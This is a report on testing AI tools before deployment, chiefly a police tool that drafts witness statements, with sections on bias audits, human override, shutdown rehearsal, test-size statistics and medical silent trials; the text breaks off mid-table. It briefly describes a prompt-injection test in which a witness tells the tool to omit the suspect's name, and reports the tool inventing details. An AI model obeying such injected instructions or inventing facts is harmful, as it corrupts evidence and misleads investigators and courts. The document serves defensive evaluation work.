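The College wants test transcripts to reflect the range of subjects and difficulty that the tool will handle. If the tool works from audio, the test should use audio. A participant in the policing workshop said that regional accents, shouting, whispering, background noise and several people speaking at once all make transcription harder. The force must also have a lawful basis for using real interviews in a test.

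Closed cases are convenient for testing because they already have statements by officers. The Hertfordshire evaluation included four such cases, for which ADA produced statements afterwards. But officers interview differently when they know a tool will produce the statement. ADA could not detect a bruise on the video, so some officers asked victims to describe their injuries aloud. A tool may therefore miss facts in old recordings that it would capture in new ones, so the force should also test it on some interviews that officers conduct with the tool in mind.

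In the College's blind comparison, an expert judges the tool's statements against an officer's. This guards against prejudice for or against AI only if the expert cannot guess which statements the tool wrote. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found ADA's style easy to detect. For example, it wrote "ceased his attempt" where a witness would probably have said "stopped". Giving both statements the same layout would help a little, but the force should still ask experts to guess the source of each, to find out how blind the comparison was.

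An expert's preference also doesn't establish which statement is accurate. In one Hertfordshire case, the officer's statement described the attacker knocking the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while in ADA's version he took the phone and ended the call. An expert who saw only the two statements could not tell which was right, so experts also need the recording and should count errors as well as choose the statement they prefer.

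Automated scores are even less suited to this. In the Hertfordshire evaluation, Microsoft's editing software found an average of 3.9 grammatical errors per statement in 14 ADA statements and 8.8 in eight written by officers, though the officers' statements were easier to read. Judged on grammar alone, ADA's statements would have ranked higher, despite the inventions and muddled timelines that officers reported. Ogbonna and colleagues note that the common scores for summaries and translations measure how closely a text resembles a reference text and can miss differences in meaning or impact.

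The College also has forces run the tool several times on each transcript. A language model can write different drafts from the same input, and an invented detail may appear in only some of them. If an invented detail appears in 10% of drafts from one transcript, a single run has a 10% chance of showing it, and ten independent runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once.

#### Metamorphic testing

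A good statement has no single correct wording, and the force may not have an officer's version of every interview. In these cases, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. The tester only needs to know how the two statements should differ, not what a perfect statement would look like.

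| Change to the transcript | Expected change to the facts in the statement |
|---|---|
| Move the incident from Saturday to Sunday | Only the day changes |
| Delete every mention of a bruise | The bruise disappears |
| Add remarks about a new partner who had no part in the offence | None |
| Swap the sexes of victim and attacker | Only the names, pronouns and similar words change |

ADA would have had trouble with the new partner. One officer complained that it introduced everyone a victim mentioned, including people who had nothing to do with the offence.

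Drafts from the same transcript vary, so the tester should first run the unchanged transcript several times to see how much the facts differ by chance. A tool that makes the same mistake every time can still pass. If it always leaves out the time of the incident, for example, none of the changes in the table will reveal the omission.

Comparing the tool with a reference system fills this gap, because an officer's statement would probably include the time. The reference can also be a non-AI method. For simple thefts, the force could test a fill-in template alongside the AI tool to see whether it needs AI.

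### Results by group

An average can hide poor results for some people. Testers divide the force's data by group, run the tool on each part and compare the outcomes, which the College calls a bias audit. The groups should include people who rarely appear in the tool's training data, even if they are common in the population. For example, the College says a tool trained on domestic abuse data might work badly for male victims or female perpetrators.

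For witness statements, the force could compare serious errors by accent, sex, disability and whether an interpreter took part. One person involved in the Hertfordshire pilot described ADA's effect on most protected characteristics as "completely neutral". This was an impression, because Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared the grammar and style of statements and did not compare error rates for different groups of witnesses.

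When the tool's results differ between groups, the cause may be the cases rather than the people. For example, interviews with men might be shorter or involve different offences. The metamorphic test that swaps the sexes helps separate these causes because it holds everything else constant. But it cannot show how the tool handles real differences in speech, so the force also needs the comparison of real interviews.

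Boban wants technical staff and policy or legal staff to review the results together, and someone to sign off on any remaining gap and give reasons. A force that finds a large gap in a tool it bought may be unable to correct the model, but it can restrict the tool to cases where it works well or require the supplier to fix the gap.

### Integration, security and misuse

Some errors appear only when the parts work together. In Hertfordshire, ADA at first replaced swear words with asterisks, as most transcription tools do automatically. That would be harmless in meeting minutes, but a witness statement should give an offender's words in full. Content filters could cause similar problems. The College tells forces to check that generative tools do not produce violent or sexual content, but a truthful statement about an assault may have to contain both, so the force should also test that filters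 do not remove such evidence.

An integration test follows an interview from the recording to the signed statement in the case file, in an environment as close as possible to the live one. It should confirm that the system keeps each version of the transcript and statement, with the time, the software version and the name of whoever made a change. These records also matter for trials in England and Wales, because both sides need to see what changed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected AI drafting to create at least three extra documents per case that the officer might have to disclose to prosecutors.

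The force should also test how the tool handles failures. The Digital Transformation Agency requires fault injection, in which testers cause failures deliberately. They could cut an interview off halfway, supply an empty transcript or mix up the speakers, and the tool should report a problem each time. If it instead writes a fluent statement from half an interview, an officer may not notice that anything is missing.

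For security, the College recommends penetration testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses, and red-teaming, in which they act like real attackers, for example by trying to steal sensitive files. Red-teaming also tests how well the organisation responds. A language model adds the risk of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in its input. A tester could play a witness who tells the tool, mid-interview, to leave out the suspect's name. Testers should also check for misuse by staff, such as an officer running a suspect's interview through a tool that the force has approved only for witnesses. If the tool could also act by itself, such as by filing documents or contacting witnesses, it would need the further tests that apply to AI agents.

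### Whether staff notice errors and override them

Human review is often the main safeguard, so the force has to test it too. In Hertfordshire, both the officer and the witness read each statement before it became final, and the officers who had used ADA trusted this double check. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were less sure, and considered subtle errors the biggest risk because officers under time pressure might miss them. They also noted that spotting an invented detail depends partly on the interviewer's memory.

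The force can test directly how well officers catch errors by planting some. It takes drafts from closed cases, changes a fact in some of them, and gives them to officers who have a normal workload and do not know which drafts contain errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 real drafts contain a serious error and the test shows that officers catch 80% of such errors. Then 20 faulty statements would reach witnesses, and if witnesses caught half of those, ten would be signed. The force can compare that figure with its acceptance criterion, whereas an assurance that "a human checks everything" gives it no figure to compare.

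The officers also need the power and the time to reject a draft. Boban suggests recording the override rate, the percentage of AI decisions that people overrule. A high rate may mean the tool performs badly or staff distrust it. A low rate is harder to interpret, because officers may be accepting good drafts or may have stopped reading them. Planting errors in some drafts can show which is happening.

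Speed has the same problem. InfoGovANZ's template includes a sample criterion that users complete at least 95% of tasks within an agreed time and have a clear way to override the system. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that faster work can be a sign that users are accepting the system's output uncritically, and that careful checking may take longer at first. In Hertfordshire, ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes of work per incident, though there were too few cases for a firm conclusion. A force should therefore measure time and missed errors together, since reducing one can increase the other.

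The test may show that only some staff should use the tool. Interviewees in Hertfordshire agreed that it suited experienced officers, who know what evidence an offence requires, and one suggested a minimum of two years' service. The format of the output matters too. Workshop participants who tried a tool for summarising video preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished narrative, because a smooth story encourages readers to infer things the recording does not show. A witness statement has to be a narrative, but linking each sentence to the matching moment in the recording would make it easier to check.

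### Shutdown, rollback and manual fallback

Before deployment, Boban has systems go through an operational acceptance test, which checks whether the organisation can run the system safely from day to day. UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, uses such tests to check that a system can recover from failure and that staff can manage and support it once it is live. For AI, Boban adds ways to override the system, stop it and reverse its decisions, with a measure for each:

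| Measure | Meaning | Use in the witness-statement example |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of AI decisions that people overrule | How often officers reject or substantially rewrite a draft |
| Mean time to shutdown | Average time from starting a shutdown to fully disabling the system | How long until no officer can create a new draft |
| Undo request rate | Share of AI decisions that people reverse | How often officers withdraw a statement after filing it |

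The best way to test a shutdown is to carry one out. During a rehearsal, the force switches the tool off mid-shift and sees what happens to unfinished drafts, whether officers know what to do, and how long witnesses wait. Officers then write the statements themselves. People in the Hertfordshire pilot worried that officers would lose this skill if they relied on the tool, and Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that officers regularly do the task without it. Without this practice, a manual fallback that worked before launch could fail two years later.

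Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, part of its technical standard, recommends automatic rollback for critical failures the organisation has defined in advance, and a human decision for other failures. The police force might define saving a draft to the wrong person's file as a critical failure. But rollback only protects future statements. To find statements the faulty version has already produced, the force needs the version records from its integration test.

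### The report and the decision

The test report should let someone who was not there understand what the force tested and what it found. Boban suggests including a result for each quality, such as accuracy, security and fairness, along with the number and severity of defects and a recommendation. Critical problems need a fix, a workaround or an explicit decision to accept them. On CDDO's four-point scale for evidence, the statement "We have tested this" scores 1. To score 4, a team has to say what the tests found, which control deals with it, who is responsible for that control and when they will revise it.

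The College sends the results to the force's ethics body before the decision. By then, the force should also have finished its risk, equality and data protection assessments. For a consequential system, it is sensible to add a review by people who neither built the tool nor gain from its approval. The head of information security and the chief constable then sign off any decision to deploy.

A decision with conditions might read: "Only version 2.3 is approved, and only for theft interviews with adult witnesses. Officers must have at least two years' service to use it and must check each draft against the recording. We will stop using it if a signed statement names the wrong attacker." The record should also list the risks the force has accepted and who accepted them. The conditions are only useful if someone is responsible for enforcing them.

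The College also advises testing the tool with a small group of users in real conditions before full use, and wants the force to make sure that the output does not affect the public during the trial. One way to do this is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but the people making decisions cannot see its output.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's conclusion about ADA's first version resembles the third of Boban's possible recommendations, which is that the system is not ready and certain things need rework. They wanted Hertfordshire to monitor how long officers spent checking drafts, involve prosecutors more closely and consider simpler cases.

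### Buying a tool without access to the model

Most of these checks do not require access to the model. A force can compare statements with recordings, run transcripts repeatedly, change details in them, plant errors and rehearse a shutdown using only the tool's inputs and outputs. It can also run the same cases through competing tools before choosing one. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests benchmarks and comparisons with competitors for off-the-shelf systems, and these comparisons are more relevant when they use the force's own cases.

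The buyer usually cannot inspect the training data, find the cause of an error inside the model or retrain it. The College acknowledges that a force without access to a supplier's code may have few ways to correct bias. The buyer can still change the instructions, the template or the range of permitted cases, then test again.

Other checks depend on the supplier's cooperation, so the force should settle them in the contract before it pays. Useful terms would include:

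- Notice of any change to the model or configuration, with enough time to test it.
- Access to the approved version until the new one has passed.
- A written answer on whether the tool learns from use, and the right to switch this off.
- Permission to carry out security tests, bring in outside testers and share the results with other forces and prosecutors.
- A ban on training with the force's test cases.
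- Logs and past drafts in a form that the force can keep if it changes supplier.
- A right to leave without penalty if the tool fails the acceptance criteria.

Notice of changes is especially important because many suppliers build their tools on another company's model and may not control its updates. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has teams ask which third-party components a system contains, what the licences require and what will happen if a component fails. For the highest risk tier, CDDO's model has a service stop when a supplier changes the AI model, which a force can do only if it hears about the change. The service stays stopped until it has passed a new validation and its senior owner has signed it off.

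A single force may have little bargaining power over a large supplier, but standard terms can help. *The Australian Government's AI technical standard*, an article by the IT supplier Interactive, mentions model clauses that the Digital Transformation Agency issued in March 2025 for government purchases of AI. Forces could also buy and test together. Ogbonna and colleagues propose a shared collection of anonymised or synthetic test cases, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn that forces are wasting effort by developing similar tools separately. Each force would still need to run some tests with its own accents, systems and staff.

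If the supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the force can run the same transcripts through the tool every week and compare the new drafts with the old ones. This would reveal large changes, though possibly only after officers had used the changed tool for several days.

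## How many test cases are enough?

In a comparison of UK and EU guidance, Yorke cites an example acceptance criterion from the UK's AI Testing Framework: reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If a police force adopts this criterion for its witness-statement tool and 85 of 100 test drafts pass, the tool has met the criterion as written. But the force wants to know how good the tool's future drafts will be, and another 100 drafts might have produced 80 passes or 90.

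NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the tested questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across all similar questions "generalized accuracy". *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Deployment decisions nearly always depend on performance across the larger population. Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* seems to refer to this performance too, since it describes the evidence for a machine-learning system as "with X% confidence, performance >= threshold".

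### What 85 passes out of 100 can establish

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval does this by keeping every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true pass rate were 80%, the standard error (the typical chance variation) for 100 drafts would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. A result of 85% would then be 1.25 standard errors too high, within the usual limit of 1.96, so 80% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 76%, the result would be 2.1 standard errors too high, so 76% drops out. Solving for the exact limits gives

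(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 85 passes out of 100, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. The force has not shown that the tool exceeds 80%, and it has not shown that the tool falls short.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When every case passes, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool can never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian methods for small tests.

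*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises testers to calculate the number of cases beforehand. The force first decides how often it is willing to approve a tool whose true pass rate is only 80%, and 5% is the usual choice. It then decides what chance it wants of recognising a good tool, usually 80%. If the good tool's true pass rate is q, the number of cases is about

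((1.645√(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) ÷ (q − 0.8))²

where 1.645 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match 5% and 80%.

| True pass rate | Cases needed to show that it exceeds 80% |
|---|---:|
| 82% | About 2,400 |
| 85% | About 370 |
| 90% | About 83 |

With only 100 drafts, at least 87 would have to pass, and a tool with a true pass rate of 85% would have roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching that number. With 10,000 drafts, by contrast, a pass rate of 81% would be statistically significantly above 80%, but the difference might not matter to anyone.

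Comparing the tool with officers takes fewer cases if both work from the same interviews. Suppose experts review 200 statements from each and accept 85% of the tool's and 80% of the officers'. If the interviews were different, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be about 7.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If the interviews were the same, and experts accepted only the tool's statement in 8% of them and only the officer's in 3%, the margin would be 4.5 points, which is smaller than the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such pairing made comparisons of language models several times more powerful.

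### Rare errors and the rule of three

A pass rate of 80% might do for drafts that an officer will correct, but the force also wants serious errors in no more than 1% of corrected statements. Suppose it checks n statements and finds no serious error. If each statement has a probability p of containing one, independently of the others, the chance of n clean statements is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

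(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and limited it to samples of more than 30.

| Cases with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible |
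|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring 300 statements without an error can reject a tool that meets the limit. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The force could instead plan a test of about 475 statements and allow one error, which also bounds the rate at 1%. But it has to choose this design at the start. If it adds 175 statements because an error turned up in the first 300, it gives a bad tool two chances to pass.

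The bound also depends on how thoroughly the experts search for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a study's finding of none. If the force's experts notice only 60% of serious errors, finding none in 300 statements bounds the true rate at about 1.7%, because 60% of 1.7% is about 1%.

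*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits like these can backfire when someone uses them in a further calculation, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test that has produced no false positives in 13,000 people, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never produces a false positive, every positive result is right. If its false-positive rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are right. At three in 13,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, the figure falls to 1.7%. None of these is obviously the number a doctor should give a patient.

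The alternative is to combine the test results with what people already know, such as the error rates of similar tools. This is reasonable for planning, such as estimating how many corrections the officers will make. For approval, the upper bound seems safer, because the force and the supplier may disagree about what they already know. Even supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different results. After 300 cases without an error, one common choice gives an average error rate of 0.33% and another gives half that.

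### Small groups

A test of 300 statements may include only 20 from witnesses who used an interpreter. If all 20 are clean, the error rate for these witnesses could still be as high as 14%. The rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. The force would need about 300 clean statements from each of five groups to establish a 1% limit for every group, or 1,500 in total if the groups don't overlap.

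Comparing groups takes even more cases. CDDO's default limit for the gap between groups is three percentage points. If 10% of uncorrected drafts contain a serious error in each of two groups, and a force tests 770 drafts per group, the measured gap would still have a margin of error of about three points either way, as large as the limit. Few police forces will have that many interviews with deaf witnesses, for example. A force can make such groups a larger share of the test than they are of the workload, and it should report the number of cases and the upper bound on the error rate for each group. For example, "no errors found in 20 statements, so the rate could be as high as 14%" is much more useful to an ethics body than "no evidence of bias".

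### Setting thresholds from the cost of errors

When a tool produces a score, the force has to choose a threshold before it can count errors. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, gives recruitment as an example. An employer that wants to avoid missing strong candidates would need a different threshold from one that wants to filter out weak ones, even if both use the same tool.

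Suppose a tool scores domestic abuse cases for the risk of serious further violence, which follows in 20 of every 1,000 cases. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns add up the harm of all errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed case as either 20 or 100.

| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm if a miss counts as 20 | Total harm if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
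| High | 10 | 20 | 220 | 1,020 |
| Middle | 4 | 98 | 178 | 498 |
| Low | 1 | 294 | 314 | 394 |

The middle threshold is best if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the low one if a miss is 100 times as bad. People often resist putting a number on harm, so it may be easier to ask them about the trade directly. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches three more cases and adds 196 false alarms, about 65 for each extra case caught. Senior officers can decide whether that is worth it, and whether they have the staff to follow up 313 alarms per 1,000 cases.

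These figures are less certain than a test of 1,000 cases suggests, because the count of missed cases depends on only the 20 positive ones. At the middle threshold the tool caught 16 of the 20, and the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%. For a rare event, the force should therefore plan the test around the number of positive cases it needs.

How strict the test should be also depends on the harm each kind of error could do. Wrongly approving a dangerous tool is usually worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one, so a force might want 99% confidence instead of 95%. The limit given by the rule of three then rises from 3/n to roughly 4.6/n, so a 1% limit takes 460 clean cases.

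### Repeated runs are not new cases

If the force runs the tool ten times on each of 30 transcripts, it gets 300 drafts but can't apply the rule of three with n = 300. Drafts from one transcript tend to succeed or fail together, because a mumbled name or confusing timeline in the transcript affects all of them. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

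A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is the total number of drafts divided by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of drafts per transcript and r is the correlation between results from the same transcript. If r is 0.5, the 300 drafts count as about 55 independent ones, and more runs on the same transcripts would never raise that above 60. If r is 1, they count as 30.

How much repeats help depends on the task. In an example from NIST, language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. The models answered each question about simple tables fairly consistently, but their results varied more from one question to another, so new questions would be more informative than repeats. They were less consistent on each formal logic question, so repeats would be more useful there. Yorke's parliamentary questions look more like the table questions, since only 5.4%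 of them changed label over five unchanged runs.

Similar problems arise when testers reword one question in several ways, or when many interviews come from the same officer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles rewordings by resampling whole questions when estimating uncertainty. But this kind of correction needs a fair number of separate questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for grouped questions still gave unreliable intervals in small tests.

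### Biased samples and imperfect graders

Adding more cases reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a biased sample. Suppose the tool passes on 90% of clear recordings and 60% of noisy ones, and 30% of the force's recordings are noisy. Its true pass rate is 81%. If the testers pick mostly convenient files and only 10% are noisy, they will measure about 87%. A larger sample chosen the same way would narrow the margin of error around 87% without bringing the estimate closer to 81%.

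Random selection from recent cases avoids this, but it may yield too few unusual ones. Yorke handled this problem by taking 60 questions from each of 19 topics, with fewer from two small topics, and weighting the results by each topic's share of the full collection. A force could do the same with noisy recordings. The Australian government's *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems* tells agencies to define how they will measure test coverage, which would at least show whether a sample left out noisy recordings.

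Graders cause a similar bias. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula for a language model that grades another model's answers, and it works equally well for a person:

observed failure rate = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

T is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and F is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a lenient grader has a T of 60% and an F of 2%, and 25% of the tool's drafts are bad. The observed failure rate is F + (T − F) × 25%, which is 2% + 58% × 25%, or 16.5%. The tool appears to pass 83.5% of the time and meet the 80% criterion, but its true pass rate is 75%. With this grader, the tool's observed pass rate has to beat 86.4%, which corresponds to a true pass rate of 80%.

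Feng and colleagues estimate T and F by having people label a small sample that the AI grader has also marked. They then make the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. In their experiments, this kept wrongful approvals at about the intended 5%, but it worked better than using the human labels alone only when the AI grader was good enough.

The method works better for an 80% criterion than for a 1% limit. If the AI grader wrongly flags 2% of good statements (F), the observed failure rate would be 2% for a perfect tool and 2.6% for one exactly at the limit. If F were estimated from 100 good statements, two of them wrongly flagged, its interval would run from about 0.5% to 7%, far too wide to tell those two tools apart. For rare, serious errors, people have to check the statements the AI grader flags and a random sample of those it doesn't.

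AI graders also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors leave out uncertainty from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, those standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On a public collection of chatbot comparisons, the usual 95% intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew. Human graders disagree too, so the force should have two experts grade some of the statements independently and report how often their grades differ.

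### Why the rules have to come first

The calculations above assume that the force tests once, using a pass rule chosen in advance. A tool with a true pass rate of exactly 80% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the force retests the tool on fresh samples until it passes, that chance rises to about 23% over five attempts. Stopping as soon as the results look good has much the same effect, and so does leaving out awkward cases afterwards. Yorke gained nine points of accuracy just by dropping the disputed questions.

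The plan should therefore settle how many cases to use, how the force will select them, which ones it may exclude, who will grade them and what happens after a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators also review and approve a draft report of the results before they set up the model.

The Network's rule of thumb is to keep 20% to 30% of cases unseen for the final test and use the others to adjust instructions and settings. A force that collected 370 interviews and followed this rule would have only 74 to 111 for the final test, too few to show that a tool with a true rate of 85% exceeds 80%. The Network says the percentages are only a starting point, so it makes more sense to set aside 370 interviews for the final test first and use whatever remains for adjustments.

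### When there are not enough cases

A force that takes 2,000 witness statements a year would need 15 years to collect 30,000. It can extend the test with simulated interviews, which are cheap and can include situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But 30,000 simulated interviews bound the failure rate only for interviews like them, and they are not independent if they all come from a few templates. The force can check the simulation by comparing the tool's error rates on simulated and real interviews of the same type.

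Testers can learn more from a small number of real cases by choosing hard ones. Suppose the force believes that the tool confuses attacker and victim only when they share a surname, as they do in 5% of interviews. If the force tests 300 such interviews and finds no confusion, the rate among them is at most about 1%, so the rate across all interviews is at most about 0.05%. With random sampling, the force would need about 6,000 interviews without a mix-up to establish the same limit. But this calculation assumes that the tool never confuses people with different surnames, and the 300 interviews provide no evidence of that. The force should therefore test a random sample as well.

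The force can also narrow the tool's use. If 370 test cases are split equally among five types of crime, each type has 74. If the force approves the tool only for theft, all 370 can be theft interviews. Leaving out a group with too few test cases, such as witnesses who need an interpreter, may be fair here because an officer will write their statements as before. It would be harder to justify if the tool gave everyone else a faster or better service.

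The remaining option is a limited release. InfoGovANZ treats a pilot as a separate stage with its own entry and exit criteria. The bound from the test can set the pilot's size. After 300 clean statements, the error rate could still be 1%, so a pilot of 100 statements should produce, on average, at most about one serious error. If experts check those 100 as carefully as the test cases and find nothing wrong, the force has 400 clean statements and a bound of 0.75%, and it can make the next stage a little larger.

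## What does running the system silently on live cases add?

When a hospital tests a tool on last year's records, every test result and diagnosis is already in the file. In live use, the tool has to produce its output before some of them arrive. A silent trial recreates this condition by running the tool on new cases as they come in, with its output hidden from the people making decisions. The trial should come before a pilot, in which some staff start to act on the output.

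### How a silent trial works

The institution locks the system, connects it to live data and logs its output, while staff work as they did before. Once the outcomes are known, evaluators compare them with the logged predictions.

In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software that runs silent trials in pathology, the study of tissue samples. It searches the laboratory's records at set intervals, sends each eligible slide to the model once, and logs the result or failure. Three institutions in New York and Munich have used it to test a model that predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The log can show slides that were unavailable, jobs that crashed and predictions that came too late to use. A test on stored slides would miss these problems because someone has already gathered the slides. The paper establishes that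 the software works at three sites, but leaves the model's accuracy and safety to other studies.

A police force could test its witness-statement tool the same way. The tool would draft a statement from each new interview, the officer would write one without seeing the draft, and experts would compare the two later. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions is harder to test silently, since it can't hold a conversation unless someone sees its replies.

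The trial also needs a rule, set beforehand, for what happens next. The force might go on to a pilot if none of 300 drafts names the wrong attacker and at least 98% of interviews produce a draft within ten minutes. It might stop the trial at once if the tool saves a draft to another person's file. After any other failure, it would fix the tool and start again on new interviews. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a medical imaging platform that also uses silent running after launch. Every model has to go through silent validation before clinicians see its output, and again if it later breaches its limits. If the problem persists, the platform rolls the model back.

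### The hydronephrosis trial

In an early example at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling that occurs when urine does not drain properly. Some cases resolve by themselves, while others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and may add tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. The developers wanted the model to predict from an early scan which children would need surgery.

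The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on each visit's images and recorded its predictions. This first silent trial covered 523 scans, and 136 of them showed obstructed kidneys. The team then corrected the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans.

| Model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
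|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | Random fifth of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image format corrected | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Format corrected, age and side added | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Format corrected, retrained | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |
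| Format corrected, age and side added, retrained | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the original model classified every kidney as obstructed. Doctors did not see its 523 alarms, 387 of which were false.

The team found three differences from the original data. The children were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The new images were PNG files, some of them unprocessed, instead of JPEG files. The results point almost entirely to the file format, although Kwong and colleagues treat all three differences as causes. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC by only 0.01. Saving the new images as JPEG files raised it to 0.84 without the age or side data.

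Comparing the children's ages before the trial would have revealed a real difference but left the main fault in place. The developers and testers worked at the same hospital, but this did not protect them from a change in how images reached the model.

The second silent trial is better evidence than the AUC of 0.85, which came from the same scans the team had used to find the fault. In the second trial, the model still flagged about half of the unobstructed kidneys, so only about one alarm in five was correct. The team had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructions, because missing one could do great harm, but the model caught 97% to 99% on the new scans. A slightly higher threshold might have removed many false alarms and still met the target.

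Kwong and colleagues took a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup as support for the model's safety, but some subgroups had very few obstructed scans. Only six of the obstructed scans in the second trial came from girls, and catching all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of 61%. Only one came from a child with both kidneys swollen.

The outcome was a surgeon's decision to operate, which can vary with the surgeon and the family's wishes. Doctors follow these children for years, so some counted as unobstructed may have needed surgery later.

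The team also used the silent period to ask families what they thought. Of the 44 who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire had not been formally validated, but the team learned from it what to explain before a trial with visible output.

### What other silent trials have measured

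Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues published *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* in *Nature Health* in 2026. They searched three databases of research papers for silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and included 75 of the 891 articles they found. According to Campanella and colleagues, the 75 evaluations came from 16 countries.

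Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied. An AUC is only as reliable as the reference answers used to calculate it, as the three definitions of sepsis at Mass General Brigham showed. Tikhomirov and colleagues also found relatively little on how people would work with the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov adds that some trials used measures with no clinical value. The published trials may also give too favourable a picture of the method's users, since a hospital that quietly drops a bad model has little reason to write a paper about it.

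No formal guidelines for silent trials existed at the time of the review. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, is trying to write some. It grew out of McCradden's work at the Toronto hospital, where she was one of Kwong's co-authors. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) describes the project's plan to review existing practice, survey experts to agree on guidance, and produce materials for hospitals and patients.

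McCradden, London and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) that a silent trial can also test data security, alert thresholds, workflow and local fairness. McCradden wants such trials to become mandatory for medical AI. In the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", where hospitals can abandon tools that don't work before spending more on them.

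### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes an NHS study that used silent running to configure software for reading chest X-rays. The software recognises 124 findings, none of which is simply "cancer", and each hospital has to choose which findings move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue.

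Seven NHS trusts ran the software in shadow mode in June and July 2024, on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. The team compared the findings with those on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, then tried three sets of findings:

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers caught | Share of all X-rays prioritised | Prioritised X-rays per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
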